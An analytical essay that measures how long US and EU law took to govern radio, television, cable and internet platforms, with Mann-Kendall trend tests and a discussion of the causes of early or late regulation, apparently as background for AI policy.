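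On June 26, 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's bans on sending or displaying indecent material to minors online. The justices held that the terms were vague and that websites had no practical way to check visitors' ages, so the law would have kept adults from material they had a right to see. They pointed to filtering software as an alternative for parents.

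The government had defended the Act partly by comparing the internet to broadcasting, where the Court had let the FCC punish indecency. The justices rejected the comparison. Congress had justified its control of radio by the shortage of frequencies, and the internet had no such shortage, which made it harder to regulate than radio. The ruling left the Act's ban on obscene messages in place, because the Constitution does not protect obscenity, so the Act still counts as a first rule, at 0.8 years.

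Section 230 of the same Act also survived, because the civil liberties groups had not challenged it. It was a response to a May 1995 ruling by a New York judge that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for libel over an anonymous post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. Four years earlier, another judge had found CompuServe, a competitor, not liable in a similar case, but the 1995 judge reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher because it removed offensive posts. A company could therefore protect itself by not moderating at all. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to reverse this. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects services that remove material in good faith.

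Judges soon read the first part broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted hoax advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in them. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to take the posts down. In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue AOL for its delay, reasoning that a duty to act on every complaint would push services to delete anything that anyone disliked.

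Section 230 complicates the measurement of lag. Congress passed it in the internet's first year of commercial life, it covers the main use of many websites, and its basic design has lasted 30 years. Someone could reasonably call it a lasting settlement with a lag of 0.8 years. But under Section 230, no public body holds platforms responsible for most of what they carry. The person who wrote a post remains liable, but that liability is hard to enforce if nobody can find the writer. Working governance requires enforcement, so the question is still open in the United States.

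Congress tried again in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, a narrower law that banned commercial websites from showing children harmful sexual material. The courts blocked it for a decade, and the block became permanent in January 2009 when the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal. Indirect measures did better. A 2000 law required libraries that take certain federal subsidies to install filters, and the Court upheld it in 2003. In 2018 Congress removed part of Section 230's protection from sites that help sex traffickers.

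On June 27, 2025, 28 years and a day after *Reno*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Checking ages online had become much easier since 1997, and the majority also applied a less demanding constitutional test.

A month earlier, on May 19, 2025, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a complaint system, and since May 2026 they have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request or face FTC enforcement. This is close to the duty Zeran wanted AOL to have, though it covers only one kind of material. The act came 30.1 years after the internet's commercial opening.

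### Europe's slower route to a regulator

The European Union began with a compromise between the American copyright law and Section 230. Under its E-Commerce Directive of June 2000, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable for it unless it knows the material is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. The directive also barred governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. It covered defamation, hate speech and counterfeit goods as well as copyright, but it created no regulator to check whether companies responded to complaints. Germany added fines in a 2017 law.

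The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, kept the liability rule and added the missing supervision. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has been on the list since August 2026. Designated services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They must also be independently audited and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding promises instead. National authorities supervise smaller services. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and the Act has applied generally since February 17, 2024.

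The first fine under the Digital Services Act came on December 5, 2025, when the European Commission ordered the social network X to pay €120 million. Formal proceedings had begun on December 18, 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*), so the case took almost two years. The Commission objected to X's paid blue checkmark, which misled users about which accounts were genuine. It also found that X's public record of advertisements was inadequate (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Its third finding was that X obstructed researchers who wanted data.

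Two larger fines followed in 2026, both against Chinese-owned shopping sites. On May 28 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for a risk assessment that relied on general facts about online shopping and did not match the results of test purchases. A very high percentage of the chargers bought failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained harmful chemicals or parts that could choke a child, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). On July 20 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to take effective measures against illegal goods. The three fines add up to €870 million.

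On February 16, 2026, X's companies, the related firm X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk brought three separate cases against X's fine before the EU's General Court (heise online, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). Temu called its fine disproportionate (Cyprus Mail, *Temu reviews options after EU imposes €200m fine*, 2026). AliExpress was planning an appeal according to Oelofse (2026), in *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*, but reviewing its options according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

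Temu also began to comply. On October 26 the Commission accepted its plan for a new risk analysis and gave it four months to produce an interim version, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Three weeks later the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Temu's controls on illegal products were also too weak. The Commission has so far won the challenges to its basic powers. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designation and lost in the General Court, though both have appealed.

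One of the three fines concerned transparency and the other two concerned dangerous or counterfeit goods, so none punished a platform for leaving harmful posts online. On speech and children's safety, the Commission has mostly reached only preliminary findings, which a company can still answer. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an overview for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) lists such findings against Meta over users under 13 and against TikTok over features such as endless scrolling. She reads them as a sign that the Commission is getting to the root of the problem. The Center campaigns for strict enforcement, and preliminary findings are weaker evidence of that than fines would be.

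The Commission does get results without fines. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that Meta's promises to simplify the reporting of illegal content became legally binding on November 30, 2026. Three days later, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. It applies one set of duties to Meta, X and the largest shopping sites, and collects evidence and promises from them, so it seems to meet the test for working governance of platforms. The natural date for this is December 2025, a lag of 30.6 years. If the test is harmful speech alone, or if a fine counts only once a court has upheld it, Europe's case is also still open.

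### A policy that worked, or a debt

The long American lag on content and competition has two common explanations, and they lead to opposite advice.

On the first question, the government chose restraint and was right to. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which Ira Magaziner had drafted after consulting industry and consumer groups. *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (Rinehart, 2024) lists the framework's five principles. The private sector should lead, and governments should avoid new restrictions and taxes. Where governments had to act, they should keep the law simple and predictable, and limit themselves to tasks such as protecting privacy and preventing fraud. They should recognise that rules for telephones, radio and television might not suit the internet, and treat the market as global.

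Rinehart argues that American platforms and online shops flourished because the government kept to this limited role. Adam Thierer, who also favors restraint, makes a similar case in Jamison and colleagues. Most of the 1996 Act's detailed rules applied to telephone and cable companies. The Act left online services relatively free, and Section 230 protected them from lawsuits.

The framework was a public decision on a known date, so the years after it are weak evidence of how fast Congress could have moved. It was also less hands-off than its reputation, since the 1998 measures on domain names, copyright and children's data all fit its list of proper tasks. The causal claim is harder to establish. John Mayo, an economist who is broadly sympathetic to the 1996 Act, warns in the same collection that its effects are hard to separate from those of the internet and mobile phones, which spread at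 the same time. Europe also shielded hosts from most liability from 2000, yet produced few of the largest platforms. Section 230's stronger protection may explain the difference, but so might American venture capital or a single large market in one language.

The other explanation is that the gap was real and is now causing problems. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) base the idea of regulatory debt on technical debt, the shortcuts that let programmers ship software on time but make every later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government stretches laws written for other industries to cover a new one instead of passing laws that suit it. They argue that the United States never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores, cloud computing and the trade in personal data, and that AI companies now build on all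 of these, so new rules for a few AI developers would leave those problems unsolved. They want Congress to create an expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data protection.

Part of this argument goes too far, because courts and agencies handle most new technology by stretching old law, and often it works, as it did with copyright before 1998. The government used an old law to protect competition in software when it sued Microsoft in May 1998 under the Sherman Act of 1890. In 2001 an appeals court found that the company had illegally protected its Windows operating system monopoly, partly by obstructing a rival web browser, Netscape Navigator. An old law counts as debt only if it has failed or if fixing it is harder now than it would have been earlier. Ramzanali and Lenhart assert the second condition more than they demonstrate it.

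They have an unexpected ally in Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the 1996 Act became law. In Jamison and colleagues, he defends much of what the government did in the 1990s but thinks it underestimated the long-term effects of Section 230, which let harmful behaviour spread without enough accountability. He also wants a new commission for AI, so, like Thierer, he is using history to support a current policy position. But he was in office then and had some reason to defend the whole record, which makes his criticism more credible.

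Restraint describes commerce and platform liability well, and debt describes data and competition fairly well, but both explanations leave out the courts, and neither accounts for the 28 years between *Reno* and the Texas ruling. Congress passed criminal laws on indecent material in 1996 and 1998. President Clinton signed both and his Justice Department defended them, but judges blocked them on constitutional grounds. Congress did not hold back on spam either, and replaced state laws with a weaker federal one.

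### The lags by question

Lags are in years, counted from April 30, 1995, except for broadband, which is counted from 1996. For open cases, the lag is a minimum, counted to December 2026.

| Question | First rule made for it | Working governance | Other dates someone could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | November 1998: federal agreement with ICANN (3.6) | November 1999: Network Solutions accepts ICANN (4.5) | October 2016, federal supervision ends (21.4) |
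| Copyright | October 1998: Digital Millennium Copyright Act (3.5) | February 2001: Napster ruling (5.8) | January 1978, 1976 Act takes effect (−17.3) |
| Children's data | October 1998: children's privacy Act (3.5) | September 2006: Xanga penalty (11.4) | April 2000, FTC rule (5.0); September 2019, YouTube penalty (24.3) |
| Spam, federal | December 2003: CAN-SPAM Act (8.6) | **Open**, at least 31.6 | April 2004, first FTC cases (9.0) |
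| Access by telephone | 1980: FCC rules on data services (about −15) | April 1995: common-carrier duties already apply (0.0) | None |
| Access by broadband, federal | December 2010: FCC rules (about 14) | **Open**, at least 30 | June 2016, court upholds rules that the FCC later repealed (about 20) |
| Harmful content, US | February 1996: Communications Decency Act (0.8) | **Open**, at least 31.6 | February 1996, Section 230 as a settlement (0.8); May 2025, Take It Down Act (30.1) |
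| Harmful content, EU | June 2000: E-Commerce Directive (5.1) | December 2025: first fine under the Digital Services Act (30.6) | February 2024, Act applies generally (28.8); open, if a court must first uphold a fine |

The choice of start date matters most in the last two rows. Prodigy and AOL had message boards in 1995, but the platforms that the Digital Services Act was mainly written for did not yet exist. If social media is treated as a separate technology, dated from Facebook's opening to the general public in September 2006, Europe's lag to the first fine falls from 30.6 years to 19.2, slightly shorter than cable television's 20.

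## Whether the lags grew longer or shorter

Radio took 8 years to reach working governance in the United States, broadcast television took no time, and cable took 20 years. Internet platforms have gone at least 31.6 years without it. Apart from television, each lag is longer than the one before, as the pacing problem would predict. Dickinson describes the problem as forcing lawmakers to choose between "reckless action" and "paralysis". If that choice were getting harder, each new medium should tend to take longer to govern than the last.

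The table below lists the lags from the three histories in years. The internet row covers only how American law deals with harmful content on platforms, because that is the longest-running and best-known fight over the internet.

| Medium and start of its clock | First rule | Secure authority | Working governance | Lasting settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, November 1920 | −8.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
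| Broadcast television, July 1941 | −14.4 | −14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cable television, 1948 | 11 at most | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| Internet platforms, April 1995 | Below 0 | Open, at least 31.6 | Open, at least 31.6 | Open, at least 31.6 |

No column increases with every row. Three come close, but the first-rule column shows no clear increase.

### Counting the pairs

Four lags are too few to fit a trend line with any confidence. A simpler method is to count how often a later medium had a longer lag than an earlier one. EPA (2006), a US Environmental Protection Agency statistics manual for people who check pollution readings, describes this method, the Mann-Kendall test. The analyst lists the four media in order of time, compares each of the six pairs, and writes a plus if the later medium had the longer lag and a minus if it had the shorter one.

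| Earlier medium | Later medium | Lags in years | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Television | 8.0, then 0.0 | Falling |
| Radio | Cable | 8.0, then 20 | Rising |
| Radio | Internet | 8.0, then at least 31.6 | Rising |
| Television | Cable | 0.0, then 20 | Rising |
| Television | Internet | 0.0, then at least 31.6 | Rising |
| Cable | Internet | 20, then at least 31.6 | Rising |

In five of the six pairs of media, the later one had the longer lag, and in the other pair it had the shorter lag. Subtracting one from five and dividing by six gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Tau is 1 when the lag rises in every pair, −1 when it falls in every pair, and 0 when the numbers of rises and falls are equal. The internet's lag hasn't ended, but this doesn't affect the result, because it is already longer than the other three and can only grow.

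Even if a medium's launch date had no bearing on its lag, chance alone would produce a tau of 0.67 or higher about 17% of the time. The four lags could then come in 24 equally likely orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Only one rises all the way, and three others have one neighbouring pair swapped, as radio and television are here. So four of the 24 orders are at least as close to rising as the real one.

Even 17% may be too low, because it is a one-sided figure that counts only the orders that rise. People also claim the opposite, that governments have sped up, and the *New York Times* chart seemed to support them. A forecaster who would have been just as ready to report a fall should also count the four orders closest to falling, which gives 8 in 24, or 33%.

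The 17% is how often an order like this would occur if launch dates made no difference, not the probability that lags have stayed the same.

The test could never have produced strong evidence from four cases. If television had also fitted the pattern and all six pairs had risen, the probability of such a result arising by chance would have been 1 in 24 (about 4%) on a one-sided test and 1 in 12 (about 8%) on a two-sided test. Researchers often ask for less than 5%, so only the one-sided result would have met that threshold. The EPA manual leaves the 1% entry for four measurements blank because no order of four can reach it. A forecaster should therefore expect a weak result whether or not lags are really growing.

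The test also ignores the size of each difference, which, according to the manual, reduces its statistical power when data are scarce. The manual recommends Sen's slope for estimating the size of a trend. It is calculated by dividing each pair's difference in lag by the number of years between their launches, then taking the median. For the four media, with the internet's lag at its minimum, the median is about 0.4, or roughly four extra years of lag for every decade later that a medium launched. But the six slopes range from about −0.4 (radio to television) to about 3 (television to cable, which launched about seven years later and had a lag 20 years longer), so their median is a poor basis for prediction.

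### Changing the dates

The three histories listed other defensible dates, so the test needs repeating under other choices. Each row of the next table changes only one part of the calculation. A plus sign means the figure is a minimum.

| What the row tests | Lags: radio, television, cable, internet | Rising pairs | Falling pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working governance, as above | 8.0, 0.0, 20, 31.6+ | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
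| Secure authority | 6.3, −14.4, 20, 31.6+ | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lasting settlement | 8.0, 0.0, 36, 31.6+ | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| First rule that applied | −8.2, −14.4, 11 at most, −17.3 or lower | 2 | 4 | −0.33 |
| First rule written for the medium | 0.9, −0.2, 17, 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Radio's clock starts with ship telegraphy | 28, 0.0, 20, 31.6+ | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Internet: spam, or broadband access | 8.0, 0.0, 20, 30+ | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
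| Internet: children's data | 8.0, 0.0, 20, 11.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Internet: copyright, or domain names | 8.0, 0.0, 20, 5.8 or 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Internet: access by telephone | 8.0, 0.0, 20, 0.0 | 2 | 3 | −0.17 |

The result for secure authority is the same as for working governance. For lasting settlement, the pair of cable and the internet can't be scored yet, because cable took 36 years to reach a settlement and the internet has gone 31.6 years without one. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US government laboratory, scores such pairs as zero. If platforms still have no settlement in 2031, the pair will count as an increase.

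The first-rule rows show no growth in the lag, but that result depends heavily on what counts as a first rule. If older laws count, the internet had the shortest lag of all, since the Copyright Act of 1976 had been in force for 17 years when the internet opened to commercial traffic. That head start helped less than its length implies. Dickinson points out that Congress drafted the Act to be neutral between technologies, and that home video recorders and digital streaming still caused disputes lawmakers had not foreseen.

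Counting only rules written for the medium itself gives three pairs in which the later medium had the longer lag and three in which it had the shorter. That row dates radio's first rule to September 1921, when the Commerce Department created its first licence class for broadcasting, and television's to the standards that the FCC adopted two months before commercial service. The lags for radio and the internet differ by only weeks, so that pair is almost a tie. The Radio Act of 1912 was also written for radio, though for telegraphy, and counting it changes radio's lag from 0.9 to −8.2 years and gives five rising pairs out of six. Tau for the first-rule milestone can therefore be −0.33, 0 or 0.67, depending on which rules count as written for the medium.

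If radio's clock starts around 1900, when ships began to carry wireless sets, its lag grows to about 28 years, longer than cable's. Four of the six pairs then rise, and by chance at least four would rise in 9 of the 24 possible orders, or 38%. But this start is hard to justify. Radio was then used mainly to send messages to and from ships, and the 1912 Act arguably governed that use adequately. Measured to that Act, radio's lag would be about 12 years, and the count would return to five pairs rising and one falling. If radio gets an earlier start, the internet should too. Field, in *Communications*, calls the internet barely a year old in 1970 and dates its opening to openly commercial business to 1992. Either start only lengthens a lag that is already the longest, so no pair changes.

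The trend depends more on which internet question is used than on any of these other choices. Spam, broadband and harmful content all give the same rising pattern, but copyright and domain names give no trend. Of seven American internet questions, four have lags of 0, 4.5, 5.8 and 11.4 years, and three are still open after 30 years or more. The median is 11.4 years, however the open cases end. If that figure represents the internet as a whole, the later medium has the longer lag in four of the six pairs of media and the shorter lag in two.

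But splitting only the internet into separate questions makes the comparison uneven, because radio raised several questions too, and the law had answered some of them, such as copyright, before KDKA went on the air. A more even comparison uses the slowest question for every medium. For radio that is the power of the networks, which the Supreme Court settled after 22.5 years. For television it is a workable national plan, which took 10.8 years, and for cable it is federal control of prices, which took 44. In four of the six pairs of media, the later medium then has the longer lag. In one it has the shorter lag, and the result for cable and the internet is still unknown. The pattern holds about as well in this comparison as in any other.

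The histories support four defensible dates for working governance of radio, two for television, three for cable and three for harmful content in the United States, counting the open case as one of the three. Combining these dates gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 versions of the record. The lag rises in more pairs than it falls in 48 versions, rises and falls in equal numbers of pairs in 20, and falls in more pairs than it rises in 4.

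All 48 versions in which the lags grow treat harmful content as an open case or date its governance to the Take It Down Act of 2025. The other 24 date it to Section 230. Whether the series rises therefore depends on a single judgment about one medium. If Section 230 was a way of governing platforms, the lags have not grown. The open case still seems the better reading, but more data would not settle the question, because the disagreement is about what counts as governance.

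In 12 of the 72 versions, the lag grows with each new medium. One of these dates television's governance to the 1952 plan and cable's to the town franchises of about 1960, which gives lags of 8.0 years for radio, 10.8 for television, 12 for cable and at least 31.6 for the internet. Someone arguing that lags are growing could present only that version, defend every date in it, and report a 4% chance (one-sided) that the lags would fall in this order at random. That figure would be invalid because it assumes the dates were chosen without looking at the result.

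### Counting households instead of years

A technology that hardly anyone owns can go ungoverned for a long time without much consequence, so cable's twenty years without federal rules were not necessarily worse than radio's eight. It helps to compare how many homes had each medium when working governance began.

About 27% of households had a radio in 1928, the year of the general reallocation, based on 8.0 million homes with radio sets in a Census Bureau series and 29.1 million households in Brower, Ruggles and Sutch's *Households, by farm-nonfarm residence*. The true share may be a little lower, because the same Census Bureau series estimates 13.75 million homes with radio for 1930, while that April's census counted 12.05 million. If the 1928 estimate was too high by the same proportion, the share was about 24%.

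Television had almost no audience in July 1941. The Census Bureau's first figure for homes with television is 8,000 in 1946, or about one home in 4,800. Cable had 2.8 million subscribers in 1968, or 4.4% of households according to the Census series. *Selected Communications Media*, a later Census table, gives cable's share as 4.7% of homes with television.

| Medium | Working governance begins | Share of homes at that date | Share at other defensible dates |
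|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | November 1928 | About 27% | 1.5% (1923), 62% (1933) |
| Broadcast television | July 1941 | Close to 0 | 34% (1952) |
| Cable television | June 1968 | About 4.5% | About 1% (1960), 60% (1992) |
| Internet platforms | Open | The great majority, and still open | |

The order changes when the lags are measured by the share of homes that had the medium when governance arrived. Radio was in disorder and had reached a quarter of the country's homes by the end of its eight-year lag. Cable's lag lasted 20 years, but fewer than one home in twenty had cable when it ended, so by this measure cable was governed earlier than radio. Across the six pairs of media, the later medium had the higher share in four and the lower share in two, which reduces Kendall's tau from 0.67 to 0.33.

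Measuring the lag from when a medium reached a tenth of homes gives the same order and makes the internet stand out more. Radio reached that point in 1925, and working governance followed about three years later. Television reached it during 1950, nine years after the FCC's standards took effect. Cable reached it around the start of 1973, more than four years after the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's rules. The internet reached it in the 1990s, and its lag has lasted more than 25 years so far.

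Measured in this unit, radio, television and cable got their rules before or soon after they became common, and the internet did not. That looks more like a break than a trend. A trend would suggest that the next technology will wait even longer for rules. If the internet is an exception, the next technology might resemble it or the other three, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

Measuring lags by adoption also makes them depend on how fast people buy, which varied widely. Cable took about 25 years to reach a tenth of homes, while radio took about five. Television went from 9% of homes at the start of 1950 to 87% in 1960. Both the years and the share of homes are therefore worth reporting.

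New technologies have been reaching countries sooner, but they may not be coming into wide use any faster. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo studied 31 technologies in 139 countries. They estimate that the delay before a technology arrives in a country fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. An earlier study by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, reported in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), also found that technologies reached new countries sooner, but that the time from invention to widespread use within a country may have grown.

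### Why four cases count for less than four

Leaving out open cases, the technologies that still lack working governance, is the most avoidable source of distortion. If a technology went on sale in 2016, its lag can be complete by 2026 only if it lasted ten years or less. A sample limited to governed technologies will therefore show short lags for recent ones, even if lawmakers have slowed down. In the present record, dropping the internet leaves radio, television and cable, with lags of 8, 0 and 20 years. The later technology has the longer lag in two of the three possible pairs, but half of all random orderings would have at least two such pairs.

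The choice of technologies can change the answer just as easily. The *regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* cover two cases less famous than radio. In the first, hobbyists tricked the telephone network into giving free calls, using devices that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak were selling in 1971. Federal agents had few laws to use and prosecuted hardly anyone until a large operation in 1990, a lag of about 19 years. In the second, high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. This became possible in 1998 and grew quickly from 2005. On May 6, 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission issued rules on automatic trading halts on June 10.

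The lag in the trading case is 12 years if counted from 1998, five years from 2005, or five weeks from the crash. Using the 12-year figure and adding both cases to the four media gives 15 pairs. The later case has the longer lag in 10 of them and the shorter lag in 5, for a tau of 0.33. According to the EPA manual's table for six cases, a rising trend at least this strong would occur by chance 23.5% of the time if there were no real trend. Adding aviation, with the 23-year lag suggested in the discussion of the notes, gives 11 rising pairs and 10 falling ones, which is almost no trend.

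These extra dates are rougher than the ones for the four media. The aviation lag is measured from 1903, before there were paying passengers, the trading rules covered only some shares, and the notes express doubt that serious regulation of high-frequency trading was coming. Seven cases with rough dates do not refute a trend among four with better dates, but they show how much the tau of 0.67 depends on the choice of communications media.

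Relying on famous cases may distort the trend as well as lengthen the average lag. Few people now remember the arguments over radio's educational stations or the fees that towns charged cable companies, so each old medium tends to be recorded with one main problem and one date when it was solved. Arguments about the internet are still going on and are easy to see. Comparing the question that took longest to settle for each medium partly corrects for this, but it depends on historians having recorded the slow questions of the 1920s as carefully as journalists record those of the 2020s.

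The 17% calculation also assumes that the four cases are independent, meaning that none affected the outcome of another. PNNL lists independence among the test's assumptions and describes the method as best suited to exploring data. The four media are far from independent. Television had no lag because it came under the law Congress had passed to fix its earlier radio law, so the lag fell in the only falling pair because Congress had learned from radio. The FCC's decisions about television then shaped cable's growth and the rules for it, and the comparison with broadcasting counted against the internet's content rules in court.

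There is no agreed way to group these connected cases into a smaller number, so the two groupings here are rough. If radio and television count as one case, because one statute governed both, the three lags are 8, 20 and at least 31.6 years. Each is longer than the last, which would happen by chance one time in six. That is the same 17% as for the four separate cases, where one pair was out of order. If cable is grouped with them too, because the same agency regulated all three, only two cases remain, and a rise would happen by chance half the time.

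All the lags in the main test also come from one country, the United States. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) records when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, plastic bags and smoking in public places, and when they made drivers wear seatbelts. A country that was early with one ban was not reliably early with another, and its level of economic development often did not predict which countries moved first. Banning products with known harms differs from licensing a new medium, but these findings are a reason to doubt that a country has a general speed of regulation that could rise or fall over a century. If countries have no such general speed, the four American lags may depend more on the particular problems than on how fast American government was.

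The trend could also differ in other countries. A country that received a technology 50 years after its invention had time to copy another country's rules before the first sale, so its lag could be zero or negative. With a delay of 15 years, the average that Fink and colleagues estimate for recent technologies, a country has less time and fewer finished examples to copy. Lags in such countries might therefore have lengthened even if their lawmakers worked no more slowly, while the United States, which often had a new medium first, had no other country's rules to copy.

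## What made governance come early or late

Whether AI will follow television or internet platforms depends on why the lags for those two differed. The table compares the four media on five possible causes and gives each medium's lag before working governance.

| Possible cause | Radio (8.0 years) | Television (0.0) | Cable (20) | Internet platforms (open, at least 31.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator inherited authority | Too little | Yes | Yes, but the FCC denied it | Very little |
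| Government could refuse something the industry needed | Yes, from 1927 | Yes | In part | No |
| Established firms wanted rules | Yes | Divided | Yes, against cable | They wanted protection from lawsuits |
| A disaster forced action | For ships only | No | No | No |
| Courts removed or confirmed power | Removed, 1926 | No effect on timing | Confirmed, 1968 | Removed, 1997 |

### Inherited authority

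Television is the clearest evidence that governance comes early when regulators inherit authority over a new technology, because the Radio Act of 1927 already covered it. The clearest counterexample is cable. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Communications Act of 1934 reached cable because it applied to all interstate communication "by wire or radio". The justices reasoned that Congress had chosen broad words because the field was changing so fast. On that reading the FCC had power over cable from the first system in 1948, 20 years before the Court's ruling.

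Institutions spent much of that time waiting for each other. The FCC asked Congress for a cable law in 1959. A Senate committee approved a bill, but the full Senate debated it and sent it back to committee. The Supreme Court justices later thought Congress might have worried more about the FCC's unwillingness to regulate than about any lack of power. When the FCC asked again in 1966, a House committee took no position and left the question to the courts. By late 1965 there were 1,847 cable systems, up from between 550 and 700 in 1959.

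An old statute therefore shortens the lag only if an agency is willing to use it and judges accept the agency's interpretation. Judges are now less likely to accept it, because in 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

Neither railroads nor nuclear energy had an existing federal regulator, but Congress regulated them at very different stages. It first regulated railroad rates in 1887, 57 years after the Baltimore and Ohio began carrying paying passengers, whereas it passed the Atomic Energy Act about eleven years before a reactor supplied the commercial grid.

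### A permit the government can refuse

A broadcaster cannot operate without a frequency, so a government that controls frequencies can attach conditions to them. The best evidence that this affects the timing of governance comes from cable, where the same agency treated two kinds of system differently in the same decade, though both provided the same service. From 1962 the FCC could put conditions on systems fed by licensed microwave links, but it did not regulate systems that used only wires until 1966. Only 250 systems, a small minority, used microwave in 1964, so the FCC could not regulate the whole industry through microwave licenses.

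On the internet, too, governance came earlier where someone could refuse permission. Whoever keeps the master list of domain names can refuse a request, and domain names had working governance within 4.5 years. Harmful content and spam still lack working governance, and nobody needs permission to post a comment or send an email. Copyright is an exception, because courts could control a major company within 5.8 years even though no permit was required.

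Scarcity alone did little to bring about governance. Frequencies were just as scarce in 1922, when the secretary of commerce had to license anyone who qualified. Moss and Fein argue that scarcity mattered to Congress only in combination with radio's power over public opinion, and that if either had been missing, lawmakers could have settled for property rights in frequencies.

Rules for nuclear energy, like those for television, came first because nobody could start without permission. Congress itself created that control. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a 1946 Act gave the government a virtual monopoly and barred private commercial use. A 1954 Act opened the industry to companies that obtained a licence. Pennsylvania State College received the first licence in 1955, and a reactor in California first sent power to the commercial grid on July 12, 1957.

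Railroads needed government permission, as radio did, but federal control of their rates took decades. State legislatures granted their charters and land rights, and could have attached conditions on prices. The difference from radio may be that a legislature usually granted a charter once, before anyone knew which conditions would matter, while a radio licence under the 1927 Act expired within three years.

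### Established firms that want rules

Radio's largest companies wanted federal control before it came. Hazlett quotes a 1925 resolution in which the National Association of Broadcasters asked Congress to license stations according to public need, with "due consideration" for existing stations. That year's radio conference rejected a proposal to enlarge the broadcasting band by about half. In April 1927, a trade magazine recommended that the new commission remove about 400 stations, more than half of the total.

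These demands explain the content of the law better than its date. Broadcasters had supported Hoover's requests for years while bills failed in Congress, and the law came ten months after the Zenith ruling took away his powers.

Cable regulation shows a similar delay. Local television stations were asking for limits on cable by 1958 but got national ones only in 1966. The economist David Henderson, reviewing Hazlett's book on spectrum politics, writes that the stations "found an ally in the FCC". Thirteen days after the FCC adopted the 1966 rules, the owner of a San Diego station asked the agency to restrict local cable systems that carried Los Angeles channels.

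In both industries, firms mainly wanted limits on others. Music and film companies likewise wanted online copyright rules for the services that copied their work. Platforms had no comparable reason to seek rules on their own content, and Section 230 protected them from lawsuits. Industry support may therefore shorten the lag for rules that protect established companies but not for rules that restrain them.

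Motives are hard to establish even for a single law. In a 2014 article, Hazlett returns to the three explanations of American radio regulation: error, bargain and public interest. He treats the Communications Act of 1934 as evidence, because Congress re-enacted the 1927 system after watching it work for seven years. That counts against error, but it is less help in choosing between the other two explanations, since the results could have satisfied lawmakers with either motive.

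### Disasters

Disasters produced two of the fastest laws in the record, but each law was designed for the disaster that prompted it. Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the Titanic sank, and the act's rules for ships could not control broadcasting. The Atomic Energy Act came a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and concentrated on secrecy and weapons.

Reactor safety rules came without an accident to prompt them. According to the NRC, the Atomic Energy Commission had been licensing reactors for two years when, in March 1957, it gave Congress a worst-case estimate of 3,000 deaths and $7 billion in damage from an accident. Television and cable also came under control without a disaster. It is harder to say whether a disaster is usually enough to bring a law, because a fair test would have to include disasters that led to no law, and histories of regulation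 rarely mention those.

### Courts

The effect of a court ruling against regulation depends on whether a legislature can fix the problem with a new law. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate railroad rates for journeys that crossed their borders. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act about three months later. After the Zenith ruling on radio, Congress took ten months to pass a new law. Both rulings concerned who had the power to regulate, and Congress was free to grant that power.

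*Reno* was different because it rested on the Constitution, so Congress could not overcome the ruling by writing the same rule more clearly, and the Court did not uphold an age-check law until 28 years later.

A court defeat may stand for years even when Congress could reverse it. Congress took nine years to restore the railroad commission's power over rates after the 1897 ruling, and the FCC has not regained the broadband rules it lost nearly two years ago, in January 2025. Radio's largest companies wanted the lost power restored, whereas broadband providers had sued to remove it. A defeat may therefore bring a quick new law mainly when powerful firms also want one.

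### Telling the causes apart

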